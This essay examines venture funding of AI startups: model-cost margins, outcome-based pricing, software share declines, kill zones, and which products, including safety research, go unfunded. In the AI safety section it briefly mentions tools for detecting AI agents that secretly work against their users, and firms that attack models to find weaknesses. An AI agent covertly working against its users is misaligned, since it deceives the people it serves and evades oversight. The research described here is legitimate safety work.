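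Actual deals fit these statements only partly. *Why Sequoia's Alfred Lin isn't worried about the SaaS-pocalypse* (Schwartz, 2026) lists one day's venture deals. More than 90 percent of the money went to Rapidus, a Japanese chip maker funded by its government and 32 companies. Revel raised $150 million for software that tests hardware. The other three deals were $5 million for an AI legal service, $3.5 million for a biotech company and $2.75 million for Escargot, which sells digital greeting cards. Escargot's product doesn't seem to pass Fritjofsson and Sellers's test.

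Five deals are too few to prove much, but companies selling AI applications to businesses also had the most rounds in Jinqiu's larger sample. Some of the best-known application startups have raised money at very high valuations. According to Alumni Ventures' *AI Is Eating Software*, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had annual recurring revenue of $190 million in January 2026 and raised money in March at a valuation of $11 billion, or about 58 times that revenue.

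The accounting startups DualEntry, Rillet and Campfire all keep a company's official accounts, which gives them the first advantage on Vidra's list, though they may look like the copies that Chahal warned about. Because all three have this advantage, it may protect them from OpenAI without protecting them from each other. Guzman and Li's older data suggest that such a resemblance doesn't put investors off.

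Published funding rounds can't show how many thin products investors turned down, but they do show that many application startups still get money. The investors' statements therefore probably describe stricter standards more than a refusal to invest.

### A price cut when the model bill stays the same

A conventional software company can survive a deep price cut because supplying one more customer costs it very little, but an application startup pays for its models every time somebody uses the product.

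A startup might charge each customer $100 a month and pay $40 of that to a model developer and $15 for hosting and support, which leaves a gross margin of 45 percent. Suppose a rival cuts its price to $70 and the startup matches it. The startup still pays $40 for the model, because customers use the product as much as before and expect the latest model, even if older models have become cheaper. It now keeps $15 per customer instead of $45, so it needs three times as many customers to earn the same gross profit.

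The table compares this startup with two other companies that charge the same prices. One is the model developer, which is assumed to spend $16 running the model for its own version of the product. The other sells conventional software that costs $20 a month to supply.

| Monthly price | Application startup keeps | Model developer keeps | Conventional software company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $45 (45%) | $69 (69%) | $80 (80%) |
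| $70 | $15 (21%) | $39 (56%) | $50 (71%) |
| $50 | –$5 (–10%) | $19 (38%) | $30 (60%) |

At $50, the startup loses money on every customer, while its supplier still earns a gross profit of $19. The supplier also earns money when the startup's customers use its model, so it can profit from a price war whichever product customers choose.

A fixed monthly price adds another risk, because some customers use far more than others. One company told ICONIQ that it had budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost rose above $1.50 as the AI kept retrying and correcting its own work.

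Gross margins on AI products are low but seem to be rising. In ICONIQ's survey, they averaged 45 percent in 2025, and the companies expected 53 percent in 2026 and 59 percent in 2027. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) reports lower margins for applications alone in ICONIQ's previous survey: 33 percent in 2024, 38 percent in 2025 and a projected 45 percent in 2026. The best conventional software startups can expect more than 80 percent.

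Coding tools have had worse gross margins. Cursor's was minus 23 percent in the quarter ending in January 2026 and had only recently turned positive by the spring, according to The Information. The margin of Replit, which lets people build software by describing it, swung between 36 percent and minus 14 percent during 2025, according to Sacra's *Replit Margin Volatility from LLMs*.

ICONIQ invests in software companies, including some that its research covers, and would benefit if other investors believed that margins were improving. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are also forecasts by executives who have good reason to be optimistic. Reported margins also depend on accounting choices. The Information reports that some startups, such as Cursor, count part of their model bill as marketing. If the startup in the example did this with $10 of its $40 bill, its margin at the original price would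 rise from 45 to 55 percent, even though its total costs would stay the same.

Application companies can cut the bill by using open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. *The AI cost conversation just changed*, by the venture firm Dawn Capital, predicts that application companies with close ties to their customers will switch to these models and keep the savings. That depends on customers having a reason to stay, because a rival can switch to the same model and charge less. However, Menlo estimates that open-weight models' share of businesses' model use fell from 19 to 11 percent in 2025, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

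### Selling work instead of software

Application startups may be able to avoid small software budgets by selling finished work instead of software. Vidra quotes the venture firm Foundation Capital, which predicted that AI companies would "sell actual work completion". A startup would then charge for each processed invoice or answered complaint, and its price would compete with wages.

A hypothetical company pays 20 clerks $50,000 each to process 200,000 invoices a year. It spends $1 million on wages, or $5 per invoice, but only $30,000 on invoice software. A startup that replaces the software can earn at most about $30,000 a year from this customer. If the startup processes the invoices itself for $2.50 each, it earns $500,000 and still halves the customer's costs. Across thousands of customers, the extra revenue could turn a small software company into one large enough for a venture fund.

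The argument assumes that the price stays close to the wage. If running the AI costs 20 cents per invoice and several startups offer the same service, they may undercut each other until the price is 30 cents. The customer then pays $60,000 a year for work that used to cost $1 million. That is still twice the old software budget of $30,000, but the startup keeps only $20,000 after its AI costs, less than the $24,000 that a conventional software company with an 80 percent gross margin would have kept from the old budget.

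Lower prices won't increase demand in this market, because a company doesn't receive more invoices when they become cheaper to process. Demand for other kinds of work may depend more on price. For example, businesses that pay for legal advice only when they have to might ask for far more if it cost a tenth as much.

Errors can also keep prices up. In ICONIQ's survey, almost half of companies said their own AI agents needed a person to step in on at least 30 percent of tasks, and only 5 percent of teams said their agents rarely needed help, according to SaaStr. If a person has to handle 30 percent of the invoices at $5 each, the average cost is $1.70 per invoice instead of 20 cents. A startup that needs a person for only 10 percent spends 70 cents per invoice. It could charge just under $1.70 and keep almost a dollar per invoice, or nearly $200,000 a year from this one customer, until a rival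 became as reliable.

A startup that sells work can therefore be very profitable if it is clearly more reliable than its closest rival, even when it is much less than ten times better. A large wage bill alone doesn't make the business profitable.

Investors have funded AI tools that write doctors' notes. Doctors spend about an hour on notes for every five hours of care, and Menlo says the tools can cut that time by more than half. Two startups that sell them, Abridge and Ambience, are now worth over $1 billion each. Healthcare organisations spent $600 million on such tools in 2025. The two startups compete with each other and with Nuance, the market leader, so it isn't yet clear how much they will be able to charge for the time saved.

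Most AI companies still don't charge for results. The share of companies in ICONIQ's surveys that charge this way rose from 18 to 23 percent in six months, while subscriptions remained the most common pricing method. A startup that charges for results takes on a risk its customers used to bear, since it has to pay for the model even when the work fails.

### The fall in software shares

If AI is reducing what businesses spend on software, application startups may be selling into a shrinking market. Many investors feared this in early 2026. Shares in software companies fell after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI tool for office work, and again after Citrini Research published an essay in February predicting that AI would cause an economic collapse. By April, a large fund of US software shares had lost more than 27 percent since the start of the year, and an index of companies that sell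 software by subscription had lost almost 40 percent, according to Bloomberg figures that VC Cafe quotes.

Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can fall a long way while sales are still rising. In the earlier example, a buyer who wanted a return of 15 percent a year paid ten times next year's profit if profits were growing by 5 percent a year. If the same buyer will pay only 7.3 times profit, a drop of 27 percent, they expect profits to grow by 1.3 percent a year. If they will pay only six times profit, a drop of 40 percent, they expect profits to shrink by 1.7 percent a year. So even the larger drop is consistent with a slow decline in profits. Investors may also have wanted a higher return for taking more risk, or decided that the old prices had been too high.

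Sales figures from the first half of 2026 show slowing growth more than falling sales. In *SaaS is dead. Long live AI SaaS*, Holterud (2026) thinks the main problem is that most listed software companies aren't growing very fast any more. Vidra observes in VC Cafe's *AI is causing a reckoning moment for SaaS companies* that shares in companies growing more than 20 percent a year had been rising while shares in slower-growing companies fell. This suggests investors were judging software companies by their growth and had not given up on all of them.

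The Israeli company monday.com, which sells project management software, shows why the question is hard to settle. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $351.3 million, up 24 percent from a year earlier, and its shares jumped as much as 26 percent before the market opened. Vidra took this as proof that investors still reward software that benefits from AI. But the Israeli news site ynet reported that the company had cut hundreds of jobs in July despite strong results, because AI was reducing how many of its customers' employees needed the software.

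This matters because many software companies charge per user. If a customer pays $20 a month for each of 100 employees and AI lets 70 of them do the same work, the software company's revenue from that customer falls from $2,000 to $1,400 a month, even though the customer still depends on the product. Total revenue can keep rising for a while if the company adds enough new customers. monday.com has begun charging for AI use as well as for users, which could make up the difference.

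Businesses could also stop buying software and use AI to write their own. So far they seem to be building a smaller share of their AI tools themselves. Menlo found that companies bought 76 percent of their AI tools in 2025, up from 53 percent a year earlier, and built the rest. But coding tools have improved a great deal since that survey, and Fritjofsson and Sellers, who think few companies will write their own software, add "at least not yet."

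Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia Capital, told Schwartz that the idea that software is dying was "overblown". He compared AI models to early personal computers, which people controlled by typing commands until easier graphical programs arrived. He thinks people in different industries want to work in their own ways, and that one model can't suit them all. He expects specialised AI companies to be as good an investment as specialised software companies were.

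Lin had just co-led the Series A round of Rowspace, whose product helps investment firms search their own financial data, much as Claude Cowork promises to do. The investment gives him a stake in being right, but it also suggests he believes what he says. Graphical programs did replace typed commands, but his comparison is less reassuring because Microsoft supplied both the operating system that most computers ran on and the most popular office programs. Model developers might likewise supply both the models and the most popular products built on them.

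Lower share prices affect venture funds even if software sales hold up. In the earlier fund example, a company valued at eight times its sales needed sales of $300 million to be worth $2.4 billion. If that multiple falls by 40 percent, to 4.8, the company needs sales of $500 million to be worth the same amount. An investor who turned down a decent software startup in 2026 may have expected a lower exit price without believing that the market was shrinking or that the product was too ordinary.

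### Whether investors avoid dominant companies

Venture investors worried about large technology companies long before they worried about model developers. They call the area around such a company a "kill zone" if nobody will fund a startup there. The think tank ITIF (2020) quotes a congressional report in which some investors said they avoided investing in companies that compete with dominant firms.

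Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2021) argue in *Kill Zone* that a large incumbent can discourage investment in a startup, even though the hope of selling to it should encourage investors, because the expected sale can put off customers. In a market where products become more useful as more people join and switching is a nuisance, people who hear about a promising startup may wait for the incumbent to buy it and add its features to the product they already use. The startup then attracts fewer users and sells for less.

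This could stop investment even if the large company hasn't copied anything or cut its prices. Suppose a startup costs $10 million to build and has a one in five chance of success. If early users would make a successful startup worth $100 million, its expected value is $20 million and investors should fund it. If half of those users wait and a successful startup would sell for only $40 million, its expected value is $8 million and investors shouldn't fund it.

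Kamepalli and colleagues tested this by studying nine startups that Google or Facebook bought. Venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40 percent on average over the next three years, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked. Investment rose by more than 40 percent after acquisitions by other companies.

Nine purchases is a small sample, and Google and Facebook may have bought startups in markets that were already close to settled, where investment would have fallen anyway. The comparison with other buyers helps only if those buyers chose similar startups at a similar stage. Kamepalli and colleagues conclude cautiously that the drop "suggests this is more than just a theoretical possibility".

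CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, argues that startups need large buyers. In its data, 82 percent of 7,247 acquired startups were too small or unprofitable to consider a stock-market listing. It estimates that banning five technology giants from buying venture-backed startups would have blocked 3 percent of acquisitions but 13 percent of the money spent on them, which means the giants' average purchase was almost five times as large as other buyers'. The argument is reasonable, even though CCIA represents the buyers, because venture funds depend heavily on large exits. But these figures cover only startups that were funded and then bought, so they can't show how many others never got funding.

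Recent AI data seem at first to contradict the idea of a kill zone. Menlo estimates that startups earned 63 percent of AI application revenue in 2025, up from 36 percent in 2024. It puts their share at 71 percent in product development and engineering, which is mostly coding, and 91 percent in finance and operations. Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Cursor, reports that 29 percent of the 500 largest US companies are paying customers of a leading AI startup.

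Menlo's figures leave out AI features that incumbents build into existing software, such as those in Intuit's accounting products. The figures therefore show no AI revenue for an incumbent that gives AI features away to keep its customers, however many people use those features.

Menlo also seems to count OpenAI and Anthropic as startups. Startups earned 63 percent of the $19 billion application market, or about $12 billion. Products for particular jobs or industries brought in only $10.8 billion, and incumbents must have earned more than $1 billion of that in coding. Startups must have earned over $2 billion from general-purpose products, where most of the revenue went to assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. If so, the startups' share shows that new companies are beating older software companies, but not that application startups can compete with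 model developers.

Investors have funded coding startups even though Microsoft entered the market first and Anthropic and OpenAI soon followed. Cursor and its rival Cognition both raised billions of dollars after Claude Code appeared. The theory may not fit this market well, because programmers can easily use several tools at once and don't need to use the same one as their friends. The market was also growing so fast that a company could lose its lead and still multiply its sales.

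SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may be a better test. Kamepalli and colleagues' results suggest that investment in coding startups will fall over the next three years if the purchase has the same effect as acquisitions by Google or Facebook, and rise if it has the same effect as acquisitions by other companies.

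## What the venture filter leaves unfunded

Investors may be right that a startup won't earn them enough because its market is too small or its product too easy to copy, but turning it down can leave a useful product unbuilt. Lerner and Nanda admire much of the venture industry's record but worry that venture capital suits only a "very narrow band" of innovations. Defenders of the industry can reply that funds exist to earn returns for their limited partners, that venture-backed companies have done a great deal for the economy, and that founders who are refused can look for money elsewhere.

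### Ideas that are slow or expensive to test

Lerner and Nanda argue that venture capital works best when an idea's prospects are very uncertain but investors can find out quickly whether it is any good. A software startup can release a rough version and see within weeks whether people use it. A startup with a new battery material may have to build a plant before it knows what its batteries will cost, and therefore how many people will buy them.

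Nanda adds in *Financing “Tough Tech” Innovation* that venture investors don't mind spending large sums, as long as the first test is cheap. Suppose a software startup and a battery startup each need $61 million and have a one in ten chance of being worth $500 million, so each has an expected value of $50 million. The software startup spends $1 million to find out whether it will succeed, and the other $60 million only if it will, so its investors spend $7 million on average. The battery startup has to spend $60 million on a plant before it finds out, and the last $1 million only if it will succeed. Its investors spend $60.1 million on average, which is more than its expected value.

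Biotech is an exception, because the system for approving and paying for drugs lets investors estimate what a drug will earn if it passes its trials.

Past returns have given investors good reason to prefer software. Lerner and Nanda cite an index of annual returns, before the funds' fees and profit shares, from December 1991 to September 2019. The last column shows what a dollar would become after ten years at each rate.

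| Type of company | Gross annual return | $1 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 24% | $8.59 |
| Hardware | 17% | $4.81 |
| Healthcare | 13% | $3.39 |
| Clean technology | 2% | $1.22 |

The investments of Charles River Ventures show how far venture investors' choices narrowed. The firm started in 1970 and within four years had put almost all of its first fund, nearly $6 million, into 18 companies. One wanted to make birth control for dogs, another sold complete systems for pig farming, and a third made strong fabrics for balloons. Only eight worked in communications, information technology or human health. By December 2019, information technology made up about 90 percent of the firm's listed investments. Patents suggest that the whole industry is similarly narrow. Between 2008 and 2017, ten classes of technology accounted for 48 percent of venture-backed companies' patents, while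 the top ten classes accounted for 24 percent of everybody else's.

Lerner and Nanda also report that, among firms applying for patents, just 7 percent later received venture capital. This doesn't show that the other 93 percent lacked money, because some had profits to spend or could borrow, and some inventions weren't worth developing. The figure also leaves out the ideas that founders dropped because they expected investors to refuse, which nobody can count.

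Low returns don't prove that society gained little, either, because a fund's return includes only what a company's owners keep. Investors in solar startups, for example, lost heavily while buyers got much cheaper panels.

### Money for chips, power and data centres

In 2019, startups in energy, materials and computer hardware received less than 5 percent of the world's venture money, according to Nanda. In the third quarter of 2026, data centre, chip and energy companies received at least 19 percent of the money Crunchbase counted, assuming it counted no company twice. The categories don't match exactly, but that difference can't explain so large a rise.

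Factories still take years to build, but AI developers now want so much computing that a supplier whose product works can expect to find customers. Nanda describes something similar in the early semiconductor industry, when the US government was such an important customer that it "virtually eliminated market risk".

The change has also reached very young companies. Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, the startup investor's wish list for early 2027, asks for makers of robot parts and suppliers to data centres, which wait three years for a large transformer. It also asks for new kinds of lender, because banks still treat a robot like a forklift. But Extruct AI's *Y Combinator W26 Batch Companies* classes only 20 of the 199 startups in Y Combinator's Winter 2026 group as hardware companies.

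Venture investors now fund a wider range of startups, but mainly ones that supply something AI depends on. An energy startup that begins by selling to data centres may later supply other customers too, but a startup with a better way to make cement is still hard to finance, for the same reasons as before.

### What venture-backed companies have achieved

Fewer than 0.5 percent of new US firms raise venture capital. Lerner and Nanda studied 4,109 nonfinancial companies that were founded in 1980 or later and went public between 1995 and 2018, and 47 percent had venture backing. Among those still listed at the end of 2019, the venture-backed companies accounted for 89 percent of recorded research and development spending.

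Venture funds look for companies that could go public, so the companies they back are bound to be common among those that do. Lerner and Nanda describe two studies that give better evidence that venture capital itself does some good. One found that companies did better after a new airline route made it easier for their investors to visit. The other used a 1979 change in US pension rules, which let pension funds put more money into venture capital, and concluded that the extra money led to more patents.

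These results support what venture investors do with the companies they choose, but don't show what happens to those they refuse. The defence of the venture filter therefore also depends on whether refused founders can find other funding.

A founder refused by one venture fund may not get much help from another. Of the 985 venture firms that invested in US startups in 2018, the top 50 had raised half the money over five years. Smaller early investors rely on these firms to pay for later rounds, so they have reason to avoid startups that the large firms won't want. The people making the decisions also have similar backgrounds, so their refusals may not be independent opinions. At the largest firms, three quarters of the partners who sat on a company's board had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford.

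### Useful AI products that earn too little

Some AI products would be good businesses but poor venture investments. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes software that helps patent examiners make decisions. Suppose patent offices around the world employ 10,000 examiners and pay $2,000 a year for each to use it. The company would have annual sales of $20 million and, at eight times sales, be worth $160 million. A fund with a 15 percent stake would receive $24 million. That is only 4 percent of the $600 million target for the $200 million fund in the earlier example, but 40 percent of the $60 million a $20 million fund would need to triple its money.

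Investors' views of which markets are too small or too difficult can change. Y Combinator wants startups that use AI to process building permits for the 19,000 cities in the United States. It reports that some of its companies that sell software to governments are growing faster than almost any others it has seen, despite the conventional view that startups can't sell to governments.

A low price doesn't rule out funding either. TypeSafe AI makes a model called Jev, which gives other software a decision and a probability instead of written text. Y Combinator mentions it while asking for specialised models that need far less computing than general ones. In October, TypeSafe AI announced $870 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others, at a valuation of $7.5 billion (*TypeSafe A raises Series AI*, 2026). The company says it has saved customers millions of dollars. Savings of that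 size can't justify that valuation, so its investors must expect customers to use Jev far more.

Free products are harder to finance because most of the benefit goes to users. Suppose a free, open-source AI tool saves 100,000 companies $1,000 a year each, or $100 million in total. If 2 percent of them pay $500 a year for technical support, the tool's maker earns $1 million a year, and any rival can offer the same support for less.

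Investors do fund free products that bring in customers for a paid one. LangChain gives away a toolkit for building AI applications and sells LangSmith, which companies use to run and test AI agents. It raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion to develop LangSmith, according to TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*. A free product without a paid one alongside it usually needs donors, as Wikipedia does.

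### Who pays for AI safety

Companies buy AI security because break-ins hurt them. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports that share for US deals in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the startups protect AI agents. Cybersecurity seed deals as a whole fell for the second quarter in a row, so investors preferred AI security even in a weak market. They could also expect exits, since in July Cyera announced a $1 billion deal to buy Oasis Security, partly for its work on agents.

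Firms that test and study AI models have raised money too. Alice attacks models to find their weaknesses before release, and its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It raised $140 million in August, according to Dina (2026) in *Schwartz*. LMArena, which began as a public research project for comparing models, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*.

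Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

All these companies can offer buyers something they want for themselves, such as fewer break-ins or more reliable models. A safety product is much harder to sell when most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, which would cost the company $2 million and everyone else $50 million. A monitoring tool that halves the risk is worth $10,000 a year to the company but $260,000 to society. If the tool costs $40,000 a year, the company won't buy it. The company would buy it if a law made it pay for all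 the damage, and might if a rule required such monitoring.

Safety research without such a customer depends mostly on donors. In 2025, the research group FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million, averaging roughly half a million dollars each. Goodfire's latest round was about 30 times as large as the 11 grants combined.

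Work that venture investors leave unfunded can later become a business they would fund. One of the 11 grants went to Apollo Research for tools that detect AI agents secretly working against their users, and companies that run many agents might eventually pay for those tools.

Paying customers also influence what a safety firm works on. A model developer has good reason to pay for a test that finds faults it can fix, but much less reason to pay for public evidence that it shouldn't release a model at all. Goodfire has a similar difficulty because a developer owns part of it. These financial ties are a reason to have some testers who don't depend on developers for money, though they don't show that either firm has held anything back.

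### Whether large markets favour replacing workers

The search for very large markets may also lead investors to prefer AI that replaces workers over AI that helps them. A startup that sells finished work competes for the money companies spend on wages instead of their software budgets. Sequoia Capital's *Services* gives the example of a company that spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant. Sequoia describes the market for such startups as "all labour spend in a category" and estimates that spending on services is six times spending on software.

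Other investors think similarly. According to UrbanGeekz (2026), Y Combinator's wish list for summer 2026 began with companies that use AI to provide services, because the world spends so much on services. Extruct AI puts 56 of the 199 companies in Y Combinator's Winter 2026 group in this category. KnowTechie describes a TechCrunch survey in which several investors in business software brought up AI's effect on jobs without being asked.

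Acemoglu and colleagues think buyers push startups in the same direction. They imagine three AI tools for repairing aircraft, including one that guides an untrained person through each step and another that helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults. An airline might choose the tool for untrained people even if it were less productive, because workers who are easy to replace can't bargain for such high pay. Startups would then build what airlines want to buy, or what a large AI company might want to acquire. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms neglect tools like the mechanic's, but they call this an "informal assessment" and don't measure how much money goes to each kind of tool.

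Gans objects in *WTF is pro worker AI* that they never clearly identify what the market fails to price, in the way that it fails to price pollution. He also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will be good for workers. A tool that spreads a scarce skill can reduce the pay of people who already had it, but so can education, and few people would call education bad for workers.

The difference in market size is also smaller than Sequoia's example suggests. A tool that saves the accountant 30 percent of her time is worth up to $36,000 a year, more than three times the software budget. But to turn that time into money, her employer has to take on more work or employ fewer accountants, so even a helpful tool may replace some labour. A helpful tool is also easier to build. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, a replacement has to work almost perfectly, while an assistant can be useful even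 if its user has to correct it. Sequoia says that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 sold tools for professionals to use. Investors have valued several of them highly, including Harvey for lawyers and Abridge for doctors.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, then used an AI model to match Y Combinator's companies to those tasks. The model matched 41 percent of the companies to tasks that workers had little wish to automate, but the average number of companies per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted AI to do it. Y Combinator's choices therefore seem to have had little to do with workers' wishes.

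*Follow the money* (Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2026) compared Y Combinator's AI startups with descriptions of occupations. The startups' products were most relevant to office clerks. Data scientists also ranked high, while judges and children's surgeons ranked near the bottom. Surgeons are highly paid, so pay alone doesn't determine which jobs startups go after. But the study doesn't distinguish products that replace workers from products that help them, which is the distinction the argument is about.

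How people use AI is only indirect evidence. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) classified 57 percent of a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude as helping the user and 43 percent as doing the task for them. AI agents have since become much better at working alone, and Sequoia reports that agents now start more tasks in Cursor than people do.

The two kinds of product can be hard to tell apart. In its newest list, under the heading "The $15-an-Hour Expert", Y Combinator asks for AI that lets people without credentials do specialists' work in areas such as taxes and medical billing. That would help the people hired to do the work, but the specialists could lose their jobs.

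### Where else founders can look

The main alternatives to venture capital suit different kinds of company.

| Source of money | Can finance | Has trouble financing |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | early experiments, and research that anyone can use | factories and large sales teams |
| Government purchases | products for schools, hospitals and armed forces | products with no public use |
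| Corporate investors | technology the corporation needs | products that threaten its business |
| Customers' payments | products that are cheap to build and quick to sell | years of research before the first sale |
| Small venture funds | unusual ideas and companies with modest prospects | later rounds of $100 million or more |

Lerner and Nanda describe a study of a US programme that gives research grants to small companies. The first, smaller grants doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital and increased its revenue, but they made up only 20 percent of the programme's $2.8 billion. The larger grants that followed had no clear benefit. The first grants paid for early tests that investors wouldn't fund, but many of the companies then needed venture capital, so they still had to appeal to investors.

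Public research money is also small beside private investment in AI. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. That is less than 1 percent of what US AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026. The government spends far more on purchases. Public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the country's health spending in 2023, so the government could create a market for products such as tools that help nurses do more. It did something similar with a 2009 law that rewarded hospitals for using electronic records. After the law passed, the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Nanda points out that a government can also pay part of a contract in advance, so that a startup has to raise less.

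Corporations have been less successful as investors. Lerner and Nanda cite figures in which corporate venture funds lost 4 percent a year between 1993 and 2013, while US venture funds as a whole gained almost 30 percent. A corporation may accept losses if it learns something useful, but it may also stop investing when its own profits fall.

Customers may be able to finance more products because AI has made software cheaper to build. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports that venture firms investing mostly in the industries most affected by generative AI now make about 8 percent more first investments, and that these investments are about 12 percent smaller, which implies that the firms spend about 5 percent less on first rounds overall. A startup that needs less money at the start is more likely to get by on what its first customers pay.

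Some founders avoid venture capital by choice. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) interviewed AI entrepreneurs, five of whom had raised money from the public through crowdfunding, which the study interprets as a way to protect their long-term aims. One founder worried that investors accustomed to ordinary software would set deadlines that led to badly made AI. But crowdfunding suits products that the public can easily understand, so it may not work for a tool that tests other companies' models.

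Small funds can back such a tool. Sequent, a London startup, is developing an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. It raised $2.2 million in November from Frachtis and from Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A round (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Investors who put in so little could do very well if Sequent sold for $100 million. If it needed $100 million to grow, it would probably have to raise it from large funds, which would want to know whether the company could be worth billions.
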